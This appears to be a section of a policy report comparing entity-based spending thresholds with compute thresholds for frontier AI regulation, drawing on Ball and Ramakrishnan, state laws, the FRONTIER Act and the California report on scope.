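In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover companies based on what they do, regardless of their models' compute totals. They expect compute to become a worse guide to capability and harder to define. For example, a laboratory might use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model below the threshold. This raises the question of whether the law should count the first model's compute towards the second. The state laws probably don't count it, because the first model contributed an idea and no part of the training.

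They also point out that some risks don't come from any single model. A company might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it, and the danger could come from using the two together. A company could also let a foreign government steal the secret of an efficient training method, and no rule about releasing models would address that.

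Some supporters of tests based on the company think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. Companies at the frontier also change more slowly than their models, so a test based on the company should need updating less often than one based on the model.

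The sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The table uses this as the only test for coverage. Its results are inferences from the sample law's wording and the state definitions.

| Developer | State laws | $1 billion spending test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software group with $40 billion in revenue, spends $3 billion a year on AI, largest model 5 × 10^25 operations | No duties | Covered |
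| Laboratory with no revenue, spends $1.5 billion a year, has a model above 10^26 | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Start-up with $80 million in revenue, spends $400 million a year, has a model above 10^26 | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Outsider that spends $20 million distilling another company's model | No duties | Not covered |
| Independent companies that each spend $200 million and divide one run above 10^26 | Depends on the state and the reading | Neither covered |

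This would prevent the biggest spenders from avoiding coverage by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, distilling a student model or moving compute from training to answering requests. Counting planned spending would also shorten the delay that comes from using last year's figures, though a company can be vague about its plans.

A company-based law could also avoid having to define when a model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in all its models, including those it uses only internally. An established laboratory could then no longer keep a model outside the law by using less compute for it.

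They accept that a law could combine the two approaches, for example by placing company-wide duties on any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The state laws partly do this. They require large developers to have a safety framework, but it has to cover only frontier models.

### Objections to spending tests

Companies can divide spending as well as compute. A parent with a $1.8 billion budget could give $900 million to each of two subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts can already address this, for example by disregarding a company's separate legal status or treating several businesses as one employer. They add that so few companies can afford frontier AI that a sham division would be obvious.

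That is convincing for a parent and its subsidiaries, but courts use these doctrines sparingly, and a legislature could remove the doubt by adding affiliates' spending together. The sample wording doesn't do this, although the FRONTIER Act is meant to. Independent companies are harder to deal with. A company could also pay $600 million to license someone else's finished model, which probably wouldn't count as research spending under the sample wording.

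Spending is also an uncertain measure. Auditors check a company's total research costs, but they don't normally separate general-purpose AI from other projects. If the same engineers and chips serve both, the company has to decide how to divide the cost, and one with a total near $1 billion would have an obvious reason to attribute less of it to general-purpose AI.

More seriously, the test misses small but capable developers. At the rental price used in earlier examples, a developer with $900 million could pay for six runs of 10^26 operations if it spent little on anything else. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous capabilities may spread to many developers behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for how to regulate them. They would still regulate the leading companies separately, because the most advanced systems may bring new kinds of risk. They also suggest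 investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

The opposite problem is burdening low-risk work. The sample law would cover a company that spent $1.2 billion on a dozen modest chatbots, all far from the frontier. Whether that matters depends on the duties the law imposes. Filing a short report twice a year would cost such a company very little, but a full audit of each chatbot would be wasteful.

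King's proposed change to the FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to cover the right companies without covering others. King would put a company in the bill's top tier if it had either high revenue or high AI spending, so that the tier includes a laboratory that spends more than $10 billion before it has customers. But the tier would then also include a large supermarket group whose AI division had trained a single frontier model. A test based on spending alone would include the laboratory but not the supermarket group.

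### The California Report's advice on scope

Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Governor Newsom had requested, compare four kinds of threshold.

| What it measures | Example | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Number of employees | Misses small, influential developers; can cover big companies that are only exploring AI |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Limited guide to risk; may need frequent updating |
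| The model itself | Score on a test of dangerous abilities | Available only after development; unclear which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Available only after release; developers of open models may not know it |

They recommend choosing a measure that fits the rule's purpose. An exemption meant to help start-ups can reasonably use revenue or headcount, while a rule against misuse should be based on what a model can do. They caution against using ordinary measures of company size as a general approach, citing DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test avoids part of this criticism because it counts only AI spending, but it would still miss DeepSeek if the company spent less than $1 billion.

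SB 53 follows some of this advice by using revenue to spare smaller companies. However, compute is its only test of how dangerous a model might be, while Bommasani and colleagues wanted compute to be at most a first filter. They also wanted a way to replace a measure altogether when it stopped working. California's Department of Technology can recommend a replacement, but only the legislature can adopt it.

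Their advice on verification has had less effect. They cite an earlier AI law in New York as evidence that a rule can fail when companies alone decide whether it applies to them, because many conclude that it doesn't. The state frontier laws have the same weakness. A state could reduce it by requiring every developer above, say, 3 × 10^25 operations to file its compute estimate confidentially, with no other duties. Officials could then see how many developers were just below the laws' threshold and check their calculations. Developers could still work out before training which duties would apply.
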